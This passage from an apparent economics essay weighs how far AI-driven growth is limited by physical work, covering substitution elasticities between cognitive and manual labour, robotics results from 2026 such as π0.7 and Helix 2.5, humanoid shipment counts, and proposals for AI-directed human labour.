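Other considerations suggest slower growth. The tables contain no robot capable of the work, so Binder treats robot-making as a blend of existing industries, made up of 40% machinery, 30% electronics and the rest vehicles and electrical equipment. The tables also average over whole industries, which can hide a single indispensable machine. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that factories for the most advanced chips might be very hard to double every year. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but added that he had not looked into the problem in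 detail. A part that accounts for little of the cost can still be essential, as the failure of a cheap O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Less advanced chips might be enough, as another reader suggested, if AI could run well enough on them.

### Resources, demand and regulation

The copper ore mined today averages about 0.5% copper. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, and mining a ton of copper would then take more than three times as much equipment. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would need about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area. Mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth slightly.

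Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining reserves. If the economy ran on nuclear or solar power instead, output would double in about a year and a half, compared with less than eleven months on fossil fuels. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder accepts is not enough. The model also counts only equipment and structures as capital, so it leaves out the land under the new factories and solar panels. Expensive land could slow growth in crowded countries, though Binder points out that the build-up could happen almost anywhere.

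Growth also needs buyers. One reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder replies in his essay that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Once its build-up was complete, an economy doubling every year would get there in less than four years. By then many people might have lost their wages, so they could buy the goods only if they owned some of the machines or received money from the owners. Governments might keep buying anyway, especially weapons. Weak demand could eventually stop the growth, but a tenfold rise in output would already be a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

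Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-up without preventing it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another, and if the United States gave them up, China would gain a far larger industrial base. This is a good reason to doubt there will be a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker reason to doubt there will be ordinary delays, because every country that wanted the factories would still have to approve mines, power lines and building sites, often over the objections of people who live nearby.

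He answers that nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter compared with that uncertainty. That is reasonable for a forecast of when the growth will happen, but less helpful for judging how soon manual work will follow remote work, because the gap between them consists of the years of slow adoption, the several years of the build-up, and the time AI takes to learn to control robots well.

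## Evidence on how far cognitive work can replace physical work

If robots lag some years behind AI that can do desk work, AI's economic effect in those years will depend mostly on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. Barnett thinks it is well above 1, while Jones and Tonetti now use 0.3 for a similar quantity. With Barnett's weight of 34% for remote work, a thousandfold increase in remote labour raises output about 300-fold at an elasticity of 10 but only 1.2-fold at 0.3.

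Cognitive work has never become a thousand times more plentiful while manual work stayed scarce, so economists borrow estimates from other cases.

| What replaces what | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Remote and in-person work in the United States since 2008 | 12.9 |
| Skilled and unskilled workers | 4, or 0.6 to 0.9 in an earlier analysis |
| Food and other goods | 0.4 to 0.6 (assumed) |
| An industry's bought-in inputs and its own labour and capital | 0.8 to 0.9 |
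| Capital and labour | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Inputs bought from different industries | 0 to 0.2 |

The elasticity of substitution differs from one pair of inputs or products to another, so a high value for one pair doesn't refute a low value for another. A furniture factory can't use varnish in place of wood, so the elasticity between those materials is close to zero. But the factory may manage with two school-leavers in place of one graduate in its sales office, and its customers may switch to metal chairs if wood becomes expensive, so the elasticities between those workers and between wooden and metal chairs are much higher.

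### The pandemic

In 2020 roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work. Between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, US GDP fell by about 9.2%, less than many economists had predicted. Barnett argues in an analysis for Epoch AI that the fall would have been far worse if remote work had been a poor substitute for in-person work. Millions of people also left the labour force, which may explain most of the fall.

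Barnett fitted the constant-elasticity formula to American data since 2008 and got an elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work of 12.9. He warns readers to take the exact value with a "huge grain of salt", because the model doesn't appear very robust and covers only one country. The value is also doubtful because it implies that a 10% fall in the relative price of remote work would lead producers to use almost four times as much of it for each hour of in-person work, which is hard to imagine hospitals, farms and builders doing.

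Barnett relies less on the exact figure than on the broader conclusion that the elasticity is well above 1. But most people who switched to working from home kept doing the same tasks. A bookkeeper still did the books, and someone else still had to stack the supermarket's shelves. The economy's mix of cognitive and physical work changed much less than where people worked, so the switch is weak evidence on whether one kind of work can replace the other.

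The tasks that moved were also the easiest to move. The fact that accountants could work from home isn't evidence about whether surgeons or firefighters could. Barnett's calculation also doesn't account for the US government's heavy spending to support the economy. Both problems make the elasticity look higher than it is.

Barnett also suggests another explanation, that people could always have done a very large share of tasks remotely but went to the office because it made them slightly more productive. He thinks it hardly matters which explanation is right, since under this one AI could take over more of the economy. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the answer. If remote work had a weight of 70% and the elasticity were 0.5, a thousandfold increase in remote labour would raise output 3.3-fold, compared with about 300-fold in his optimistic case.

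### Skilled and unskilled workers

Barnett also uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, because jobs that require a degree are more likely to be remote. Economists usually estimate it from wages. If graduates and other workers can easily replace each other, an increase in the number of graduates hardly affects the gap in pay. The usual equation is

ln(w_S / w_U) = constant − (1/σ) × ln(L_S / L_U),

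where w_S and w_U are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, L_S and L_U are their numbers, and σ is the elasticity. If a 10% rise in the relative number of graduates lowers their relative pay by about 5%, σ is 2. If it lowers their pay by about 2.5%, σ is 4.

Barnett cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), puts the average elasticity at 4 after correcting for biases, with a lower bound of 2 and smaller values in developing countries.

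Three years earlier, the same four economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021). They collected 729 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two from 76 studies. The average was 1.9, but their corrected value for the United States was 0.6 to 0.9.

Both versions correct for the same two biases. One is measurement error, which pulls the estimate of 1/σ towards zero and so makes σ look too large. If the true value of 1/σ is 1/2 and noise reduces the estimate to 1/4, σ appears to be 4 instead of 2.

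The other is publication bias, researchers' tendency to leave out results that are statistically insignificant or look wrong. In 2021 Havranek and colleagues concluded that the missing results were mostly low values of σ, so they lowered the average. In 2024 they concluded that the published values of 1/σ were too large. Correcting for that raises σ, and this correction outweighed the one for measurement error.

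The later approach seems sounder, since the best-known studies estimate 1/σ. But the average moved from below 1 to 4 when the same economists revised their corrections, so it does not firmly support a high elasticity.

A value of 4 might not apply to AI anyway. Havranek and colleagues explain that skilled workers can replace unskilled ones by taking menial jobs. A graduate who can't find office work can drive a van, but an AI without a body can't. Education also doesn't match the division between cognitive and physical work, since surgeons are highly educated and work with their hands, while many call-centre workers have no degree and could work from home. The elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers therefore probably overstates how well AI could replace manual labour.

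### The origin of Barnett's low case

Barnett based his pessimistic value of 0.5 on substitution between food and other goods because food is exceptionally hard to replace. For example, a starving person gains little from a refrigerator.

The figure goes back to a model of monetary policy in developing countries, which economists built to find out whether central banks should respond to food prices. They set the elasticity, which describes how households react when food becomes more expensive, at 0.6 and assumed that households need about a third of their usual food to survive. They chose 0.6 because it made demand for food respond to prices about as weakly as in an estimate from the US Department of Agriculture. Their results were similar when they dropped the survival assumption and lowered the elasticity to 0.38.

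The number is therefore an assumption about consumer purchases in countries where food takes up a large part of household budgets, not a measurement of how firms combine different kinds of work. The elasticity in production could be lower. If it were 0.1, for example, Barnett's lowest gain would shrink from about 50% to about 5%.

### Substitution within production

Measurements of how industries use their inputs give much lower values. Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, used yearly data on 30 American industries from 1997 to 2013. In four of Atalay's example industries, including furniture, a 1% rise in the relative price of the main input went with a rise of about 0.85% in its share of spending on inputs. Firms therefore cut the quantity by only about 0.15%, an elasticity of 0.15. This suggests that furniture makers, for example, cannot easily do without wood.

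Prices and quantities can also move together for other reasons, such as a new production method. To isolate the effect of prices, Atalay used changes in military spending, which raise the prices of what the military's suppliers make. The estimated elasticity between inputs from different industries was about −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the upper end of the likely range was about 0.2. The elasticity between bought-in inputs as a whole and an industry's own labour and capital was 0.8 to 0.9, though this estimate is much less precise.

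These values describe what firms do within a year. A furniture maker can't redesign its chairs and replace its machines that quickly, but it might over a decade. Atalay found a somewhat larger elasticity between inputs over two-year periods, which is a small sign that substitution gets easier with time. Wood and varnish are also physical inputs, so the difficulty of replacing one with the other is only indirect evidence about whether designers can replace carpenters.

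*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) studies how low elasticities of substitution affect a whole economy. Its main calibration sets the elasticity at 0.9 between the products consumers buy, 0.5 between bought-in inputs and an industry's labour and capital, and 0.001 between the bought-in inputs themselves. Such values are hard to estimate, so these are assumptions more than measurements.

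Baqaee and Farhi found that accounting for how hard it is to replace one input with another almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. They also found that slow-growing bottleneck industries took a total of 20 percentage points off American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014. That supports the economists who stress weak links, although the drag was only about 0.3 percentage points a year. It could be greater if AI improved some industries much faster than others.

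### Capital and labour

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity on research into how easily machines and other capital replace workers. In January 2026 they cited estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 from one recent study and 0.5 to 0.7 from another, and surveys with medians of around 0.5.

One of the surveys they cite, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, has a more complicated result. It collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. Correcting for publication bias and two problems of method lowered this to 0.3. The corrections make a large difference, as they do for skilled and unskilled workers, but here both values are below 1.

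Jones and Tonetti need the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks that are already automated and also give them tasks that people used to do. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, while the elasticity between tasks includes only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore conclude that the elasticity between tasks should be 0.5 or lower.

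It is less certain that estimates of substitution between capital and labour apply to cognitive and physical work. Capital includes both payroll software and forklifts, and labour includes both clerks and warehouse workers, so these estimates mix office automation with factory automation, which may differ.

### An elasticity that falls as AI spreads

Even a good estimate of today's elasticity might not apply to a thousandfold increase in remote labour. Suppose an economy consists of an accounting firm, which produces 34% of output, and a bricklaying firm, which produces the rest. Remote work is three-quarters of the accounting firm's costs and a quarter of the bricklaying firm's, and in-person work is the rest. Within each firm, the two kinds of work can hardly replace each other.

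Customers, however, readily switch from brickwork to accounts when accounts get cheaper. The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of the customers' and firms' elasticities. If the customers' elasticity is 44, the average starts at about 10, the value in Barnett's optimistic case.

If AI makes remote work almost free, accounts become cheap, customers switch to them, and the bricklayers take in-person jobs at the accounting firm. At the start, 58 of every 100 units of cost were in-person work. Producing 100 units of accounts still takes 25 units of in-person work, so those 58 units can support at most 232 units of accounts. Output stops growing at about 2.3 times its starting level. By then customers have almost no brickwork left to give up, so remote work can replace in-person work only within the accounting firm, where this is nearly impossible. The elasticity of substitution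 for the whole economy has fallen from about 10 to almost zero.

The table compares this case, in its third row, with three others.

| Customers' elasticity | Remote share of costs (accounting, bricklaying) | Elasticity within firms | Whole economy's elasticity at the start | Output with 1,000 times the remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99%, 1% | 10 | 10 | About 300 times |
| 10 | 99%, 1% | 0.01 | 9.6 | Over 50 times |
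| 44 | 75%, 25% | 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 75%, 25% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.1 times |

The economy starts with almost the same elasticity in the first three rows, so data from small changes could hardly distinguish them. Yet their final outputs differ by a factor of more than 100. This is a serious problem for Barnett's optimistic case, which assumes that the elasticity stays at 10.

The example doesn't show that a ceiling of 2.3 is likely, because an elasticity of 44 means that people would readily accept a set of accounts in place of a wall. The last row uses Baqaee and Farhi's more believable value for consumers, which gives a gain of only about 11%, but that elasticity is low from the start, so nobody would mistake it for 10.

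In the second row, output still rises more than 50-fold before in-person work limits it, because accounting needs so little of that work. A limit that high wouldn't prevent an economic transformation. The example also assumes that firms never use cheap design work to find methods that need less in-person work. Such methods would raise the limit.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from industries in which AI has made cognitive work much cheaper. Suppose remote work starts with 34% of income and its price then halves relative to that of in-person work. Its share would fall to about 27% if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, but rise to about 51% if the elasticity is 2. A difference that large should be visible even in rough statistics.

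Jones and Tonetti make a similar comparison for computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computing has become vastly cheaper. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, as it would if the elasticity were below 1.

This is perhaps the most relevant evidence so far, since computers have done a limited kind of cognitive work cheaply for decades. But the share also tends to rise when computers take over new tasks, and AI could take them over much faster than earlier computers did. Researchers would therefore need to record which tasks AI does in each industry as well as what firms pay for it.

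Researchers would also need separate estimates for design, manufacturing, installation and repair, because an average for the whole economy can hide which stage will limit output. Following the same firms for five or ten years would show whether cheap design eventually reduces the hours that fitters spend on each heat pump. Records of which jobs displaced office workers take would also help, since each worker who moves into manual work raises the maximum possible output.

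The pandemic could still provide better evidence. Researchers could compare industries that lost in-person workers with similar ones that did not, adjusting for government support. That would measure the effect of a shortage of physical work, which is closer to the question than the number of people who worked from home.

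## Evidence on what robots can do

The elasticity between cognitive and physical work matters only until machines can do both, which Binder expects to happen soon after AI can do all remote work. Robots in 2026 can already fold laundry, make espresso and peel vegetables without a human operator. The best robots often succeed more than 90% of the time on tasks from their training. The average success rate falls to between 56% and about 80% on new tasks or in unfamiliar homes.

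### From camera images to movements

Most leading systems are *vision-language-action models*. To make one, developers take a model that has already learned from pictures and text and train it further to produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. When a user asks it to peel vegetables, it works like this:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, photograph the scene. The model receives these pictures, some frames from the last few seconds and the current positions of the robot's joints.
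2. A second model turns the request into a first step, such as "pick up the peeler".
3. An image generator can draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later, for instance the gripper closed around the peeler's handle. Words rarely specify how to hold a handle, but a picture can.
4. The part of the model that controls movement starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 small movement commands. On most of the company's robots, these cover one second.
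5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new set based on newer pictures.

The plan changes two or three times a second, so the robot can adjust when a carrot rolls away. Because the robot has to work quickly, the model is small, with about five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and it is trained to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

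A humanoid has to keep its balance as well. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a slow model that interprets the goal and a fast one that produces movements 200 times a second. The company later added a third layer, which it trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, likewise pairs a model that plans the steps with one that carries them out.

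### Learning by imitation and by trial

Training starts with imitation. A person controls a robot from a distance while the robot records its camera images and movements. Developers then adjust the model to maximise

E[log π(a | o, C)].

Here o is what the robot has just observed, C is the instruction and any other context, and a is the sequence of movements the operator made next. π(a | o, C) is the probability the model gives those movements, and E is the average over all the recordings. In effect, the model learns to predict what a skilled operator would do next.

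The robots' own attempts also serve as training data. Physical Intelligence had earlier used *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error that rewards success, to train separate models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. π0.7 learned from recordings of those models at work, including failures and moments when a person stepped in to correct the robot.

Simply imitating all this material would teach the robot to make mistakes. People therefore scored the attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the errors, and the model received these labels during training. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. In a test on laundry, adding poorer demonstrations could make a model trained without labels worse, while the model trained with them kept improving.

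### Why robots have less to learn from

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move. Each hour of teleoperation data requires a robot, an operator and a physical place with real objects.

Some developers collect training data without using a robot. For *RDT2*, a general-purpose model for controlling different robot arms, researchers used a portable hand-held device to record more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations, about five years of full-time work for one person. Figure announced in *Project Go-Big* that it would instead train on first-person video of human activity, with help from Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that more than 90,000 people a week now contribute to the resulting dataset,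 called Index, which grows by about 35 minutes of activity every second, or 10,000 hours of activity in less than five hours.

Training data is therefore less scarce than it was, but an hour of recorded human activity is less useful for training a robot than an hour of the robot's own activity. People's hands differ from the robot's, and a video doesn't show how hard someone is squeezing. Figure still needs robot data for each chore. Simulation is another source of data, but *Physical AI* treats transferring skills from simulators to real robots as one of the field's main challenges.

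The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on simple new tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

### Trained tasks and new ones

π0.7 matched the specialist models at espresso, boxes and laundry without any extra training for those jobs, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster. This is a real gain in breadth, since one model now does what previously took several.

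A harder test used a pair of large industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had taught its models to fold laundry mostly on small, light arms and had no laundry recordings from the large ones. π0.7 still folded a shirt with the large arms in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who had never folded a shirt with those arms either. The model also switched from gripping the cloth at an angle to gripping it from straight above, which suits the larger arms.

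That comparison shows how well the skill transfers to another body, but not that the robot folds as well as a person. The operators were making their first attempts with an awkward machine, and they would hardly ever fail to fold a shirt with their own hands.

π0.7 still needs help with longer new tasks. It fails when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task its robot training never included, but a person can talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Physical Intelligence then trained the planning model on the spoken instructions, without recording any new movements. After that, the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with coaching.

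Success rates on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, ranged from 60% to 80%. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell whether a task is new, because their data contain so many scenes that some may show a related skill.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalisation to new settings and objects the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. Figure has since run the largest published test of this generalisation on humanoids. On September 17, 2026, it released results from 30 rented homes around San Francisco for Helix 2.5, the model that controls its Figure 03 robot.

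According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, Figure collected no data in the homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training for these chores. Staff scattered the toys and rumpled the beds without following a fixed layout. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without anyone having to step in for safety. For comparison, Figure trained a second model the same way but skipped the initial training on the recordings of human activity.

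| Chore | Required result | Without human recordings | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| **All three** | | **35 of 420 (8%)** | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

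The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 adds, in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), that the evaluation was blind. It also reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much data for each chore, did as well in the 30 new homes as its predecessor had done at a single site where it had trained.

Only the homes and objects were new, though. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere and used a separate version of the model for each. If Figure's counts are right, the model generalises at least somewhat to new homes, because a robot that had merely memorised its training rooms could not make two-thirds of the beds in houses it had never entered. That would contradict competitors' claim that the model doesn't generalise at all, reported in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The test didn't cover chores the robot hadn't been trained on, such as cleaning an oven.

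The robot is also slow at some of this work. In Figure's demonstration, it took over five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), though it tidied a room in about a minute and a half.

### How much carries over from cognitive AI

The results of 2026 only partly support the prediction that better language models will produce more dexterous robots, which would follow if cognitive skill carried over directly to manipulation.

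Helix 2.5 is evidence that a robot can learn a physical skill without a language model's general knowledge. The previous version began as a model trained on pictures and text, but Park reports that Figure trained the new one from scratch on Index alone, which consists of recordings of people moving. Its ability to make beds in unfamiliar rooms therefore came from those recordings.

General knowledge helps π0.7, mostly with working out what to do. The model can follow a request to pick up the object one would use to eat soup. All its recordings of food moving between the fridge and the microwave went in one direction, and it could reverse the trip only with help from the image generator, which had learned from pictures and videos on the web. The air fryer task also supports this, since words were enough to get the robot to combine movements it could already make.

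This matches Wu and colleagues' finding that GPT-6 Astra, when controlling robot arms, was better at judging where things were than at supplying the joint angles. Binder expects a more capable AI to learn the movements quickly on its own, but today's robots learn them from enormous numbers of examples.

### Holson's household tasks

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household challenges for robots, in five groups: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work. Each group has an easy, a medium and a hard task. These tasks suit the question better than backflips do, because they require dexterity and almost any adult can do them.

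Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had done the hardest task in three of the groups. They went through a self-closing door with a lever handle, used a key and washed a greasy pan. Two of the hardest tasks remained. The robots could not hang up a dress shirt that started partly inside out, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and they could not peel an orange without a tool. Both failures had more to do with the hand than with the program controlling it.

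The company first trained its models specially for these tasks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can do some of them without such training, including making a peanut butter sandwich and driving through a door. But one success on video completes a challenge of this kind, and an employer would want to know how often the robot would succeed over a thousand attempts.

### Small errors in long tasks

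Manual jobs consist of many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | Job of 20 steps | Job of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

This helps explain why Helix 2.5 did worst at tidying toys, which looks like the easiest of its chores. Its 40% success rate with 14 toys implies that it dealt with each toy correctly about 94% of the time, while its 62% success rate with four towels implies only about 89% per towel. The robot was probably more reliable with each toy than with each towel, but it had more chances to fail.

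The same arithmetic makes progress look sudden. Without the recordings of human activity, the implied success rate per toy was about 81%. Raising that rate to 94% increased the success rate for the whole room from 5% to 40%, and raising it to 99% would increase the whole-room rate to 87%.

Retrying failed steps can greatly increase the share of jobs a robot finishes. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish only 12% of 20-step jobs. If it notices each failure and can try once more, its success rate per step rises to 99% and it finishes 82%. In Figure's demonstration, the robot missed a toy, changed its angle and picked it up on the second attempt. A second attempt doesn't help after a robot has dropped a glass or cut the wrong cable, so repair work and care need higher reliability at each step than tidying does.

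Failures also reduce the labour a robot saves. Suppose a chore takes a person five minutes, checking the robot's work takes one, and the person must redo any failed chore from the beginning. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time then saves an average of 1.8 minutes per chore. One that succeeds 95% of the time saves 3.75 minutes, about twice as much.

### Working without touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, argued in 2025 that robots will not become dexterous by learning from video, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks points to an experiment in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it, but about four times as long with anaesthetised fingertips.

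Binder replies that people with numb fingers or simple prostheses still do a lot of manual work. The person in the experiment, for example, did light the match. In this view, lacking touch slows work, which matters less for a machine that doesn't need sleep.

π0.7 gives Binder some support. It receives camera images and joint positions but no signals from touch sensors, and its hands are simple two-jawed grippers. Yet it can peel a cucumber and operate an espresso machine. Cameras on the wrists evidently make up for some of the missing touch, as long as they can see the point of contact.

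Robots can't always see what they need to work on. An electrician may have to find a damaged cable under a floor by feel, and no result from 2026 shows a robot doing comparable work. Brooks is probably right that jobs like this require touch. Developers seem to take his point seriously, since the Figure 03 has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that, according to Fox, detect a force of three grams. Testing the same robot with its touch sensors on and off would show how much they contribute.

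### Specific skills or general usefulness

Yann LeCun said in October 2025 that none of the companies making humanoid robots knew how to make them smart enough to be generally useful. He accepted that the companies could train robots for particular factory jobs, but argued that a home robot would need a *world model*, which predicts the results of the different actions the robot could take.

Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), has called doing work in unseen places the "holy grail for robotics" and presented the 30 homes as evidence that his company can do it. Figure also says that Helix 2.5 improved predictably with more human data, as language models did with more text. If that continues, more recordings and computing power would keep improving the robots. Fox reports that the company has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing.

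This answers LeCun's doubt about new places but not about new jobs. π0.7 goes further on new jobs, partly because its developers have started to add something like what he said was missing. Its image generator, which they call a lightweight world model, predicts what the scene should look like after the next step. It doesn't compare the consequences of different actions, so it is far from what LeCun has in mind. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's own caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

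### Humanoids in use

Companies are already buying humanoid robots in large numbers. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a figure consistent with this, over 22,000 for the first half of the year.

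Other counts are much higher. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that China alone shipped over 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year. The counts probably differ partly because only some include machines with a human-like upper body on wheels, or small models for education and entertainment.

Growth rates are even less reliable, because they depend on two uncertain counts. Two firms that both count 16,000 robots this year will report growth of 100% and 300% if one counted 8,000 last year and the other 4,000. The 300% rise in the title of Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Up 300%*, is therefore compatible with much lower growth figures from other sources.

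Shipments are also a poor measure of how much manual work the robots do. Counterpoint attributes most of the third-quarter growth to robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. A photograph in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows one demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park. Its maker, AgiBot, which Counterpoint ranks first in the world, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of about $300 million. Its average price was therefore no more than about $31,000, close to the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a mass-produced humanoid. Binder's price is already plausible, but these robots can't yet replace the worker in his calculation.

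A pilot at BMW's factory in South Carolina is a better example of useful work. Salvador reports that over ten months in 2025, Figure's previous robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. That is about one part every 50 seconds, and a full-time employee would have worked more hours over the same ten months. BMW also had to install safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage. The job was repetitive and done in controlled surroundings, so it resembles what ordinary industrial robots have done for decades.

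Home robots on sale still rely on people. 1X, a rival of Figure, is taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000 or $499 a month. The company promises only basic autonomy at first, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder chores. A video of NEO at work is therefore evidence of what AI can do only if the viewer knows that nobody was helping. There is even less evidence that robots can do care work. Salvador cites a review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life, but these studies don't show that a humanoid can safely wash or lift anyone.

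### Factories, warehouses and roads

Humanoids are a tiny part of robotics. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and over 600,000 new installations. Amazon alone had more than a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, and many of them carry shelves or carts across floors laid out for them. These machines need little general intelligence because engineers have removed most of the variety from their surroundings.

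Driverless cars show what machines can do when engineers can't remove that variety. They are the most advanced case of AI operating a machine in public, a kind of work that makes up 6% of labour in Binder's breakdown. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. In confusing situations the car can request guidance from remote staff, but they don't steer it. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

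So AI can operate a machine more safely than people do, even among unpredictable pedestrians. But driving is easier than manual work in some ways. A robot hand has many joints, while a car has only a few controls, and the hand has to touch things in exactly the right way rather than avoid them. A car can also usually slow down and stop when the situation is unclear, which a robot halfway through lifting a patient can't do.

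The slow spread of driverless cars, which Charles Jones uses as a warning, may not be typical of manual work. Cars have to be extremely reliable because a rare mistake can kill someone, but mistakes in many manual jobs do less harm. A warehouse can still use a robot that drops one parcel in a thousand, so robots may spread through such work well before they are as reliable as a driverless car. Wiring a house or lifting a patient is closer to driving, because a single error can be fatal.

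## Whether people directed by AI could supply the manual work

An AI without a body may be able to get manual work done before robots can do it, by telling people what to do. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could install heat pumps or assemble machines while an AI watched through a camera and explained each step. If this worked on a large scale, manual labour would be much less scarce than the models of bottleneck tasks assume.

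### People first, robots later

The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that people directed by AI could supply the manual work. He says that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their paid time looking at things or deciding what to change, and that AI could take over that part. An untrained worker would wear a headset connected to a smartphone, through which the AI could see, hear and coach him.

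Shulman expects AI direction to increase both the amount of manual labour and its productivity. He supposes that physical hand motions make up about 10% of work, so a rich country that moved everyone into manual work would have ten times as much of it. Average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. If coaching brought typical workers closer to the best, he thinks their productivity might rise five- or tenfold.

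Shulman would use much of this labour to build robots. The car industry makes over 60 million cars a year, and the same mass of machinery would be enough for about a billion human-sized robots. He expects the robots to be doing more physical work than people within a year, after which human manual labour would no longer matter much.

Davidson and Hadshar put the stages in the same order. In *The Industrial Explosion*, they argue that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If "a few years" means five, that is growth of about 58% a year before robots have replaced human labour. In their account, the second stage is robot factories that build more robot factories, and the third is atomically precise manufacturing, which Davidson and MacAskill also discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

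Shulman's 10% is a guess, and it probably leads to an overestimate of the available labour. Some of the time an electrician spends not doing manual work goes to driving to a house or waiting for its owner, and a faster diagnosis would not reduce that time.

The comparison of incomes also overstates what AI coaching could add. It compares the average income worldwide with the pay of a skilled minority, and part of the gap comes from better machines, roads and companies. Coached workers would still need equipment and materials, such as scaffolding, bricks and a mixer for a bricklayer. Shulman calls his own estimate naive because it ignores the time needed to build new tools for the workers.

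### One task in 20, or one in three

Binder uses similar arithmetic to argue that a few tasks that machines can't yet do would not stop an industrial explosion. Suppose machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks, and the remaining one, which people have to do, already employs 5% of workers. If the other 95% join them, the task gets 20 times as much labour, so output can grow 20-fold before the economy needs more people. An economy that doubled every year would take about 4.3 years to grow that much, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

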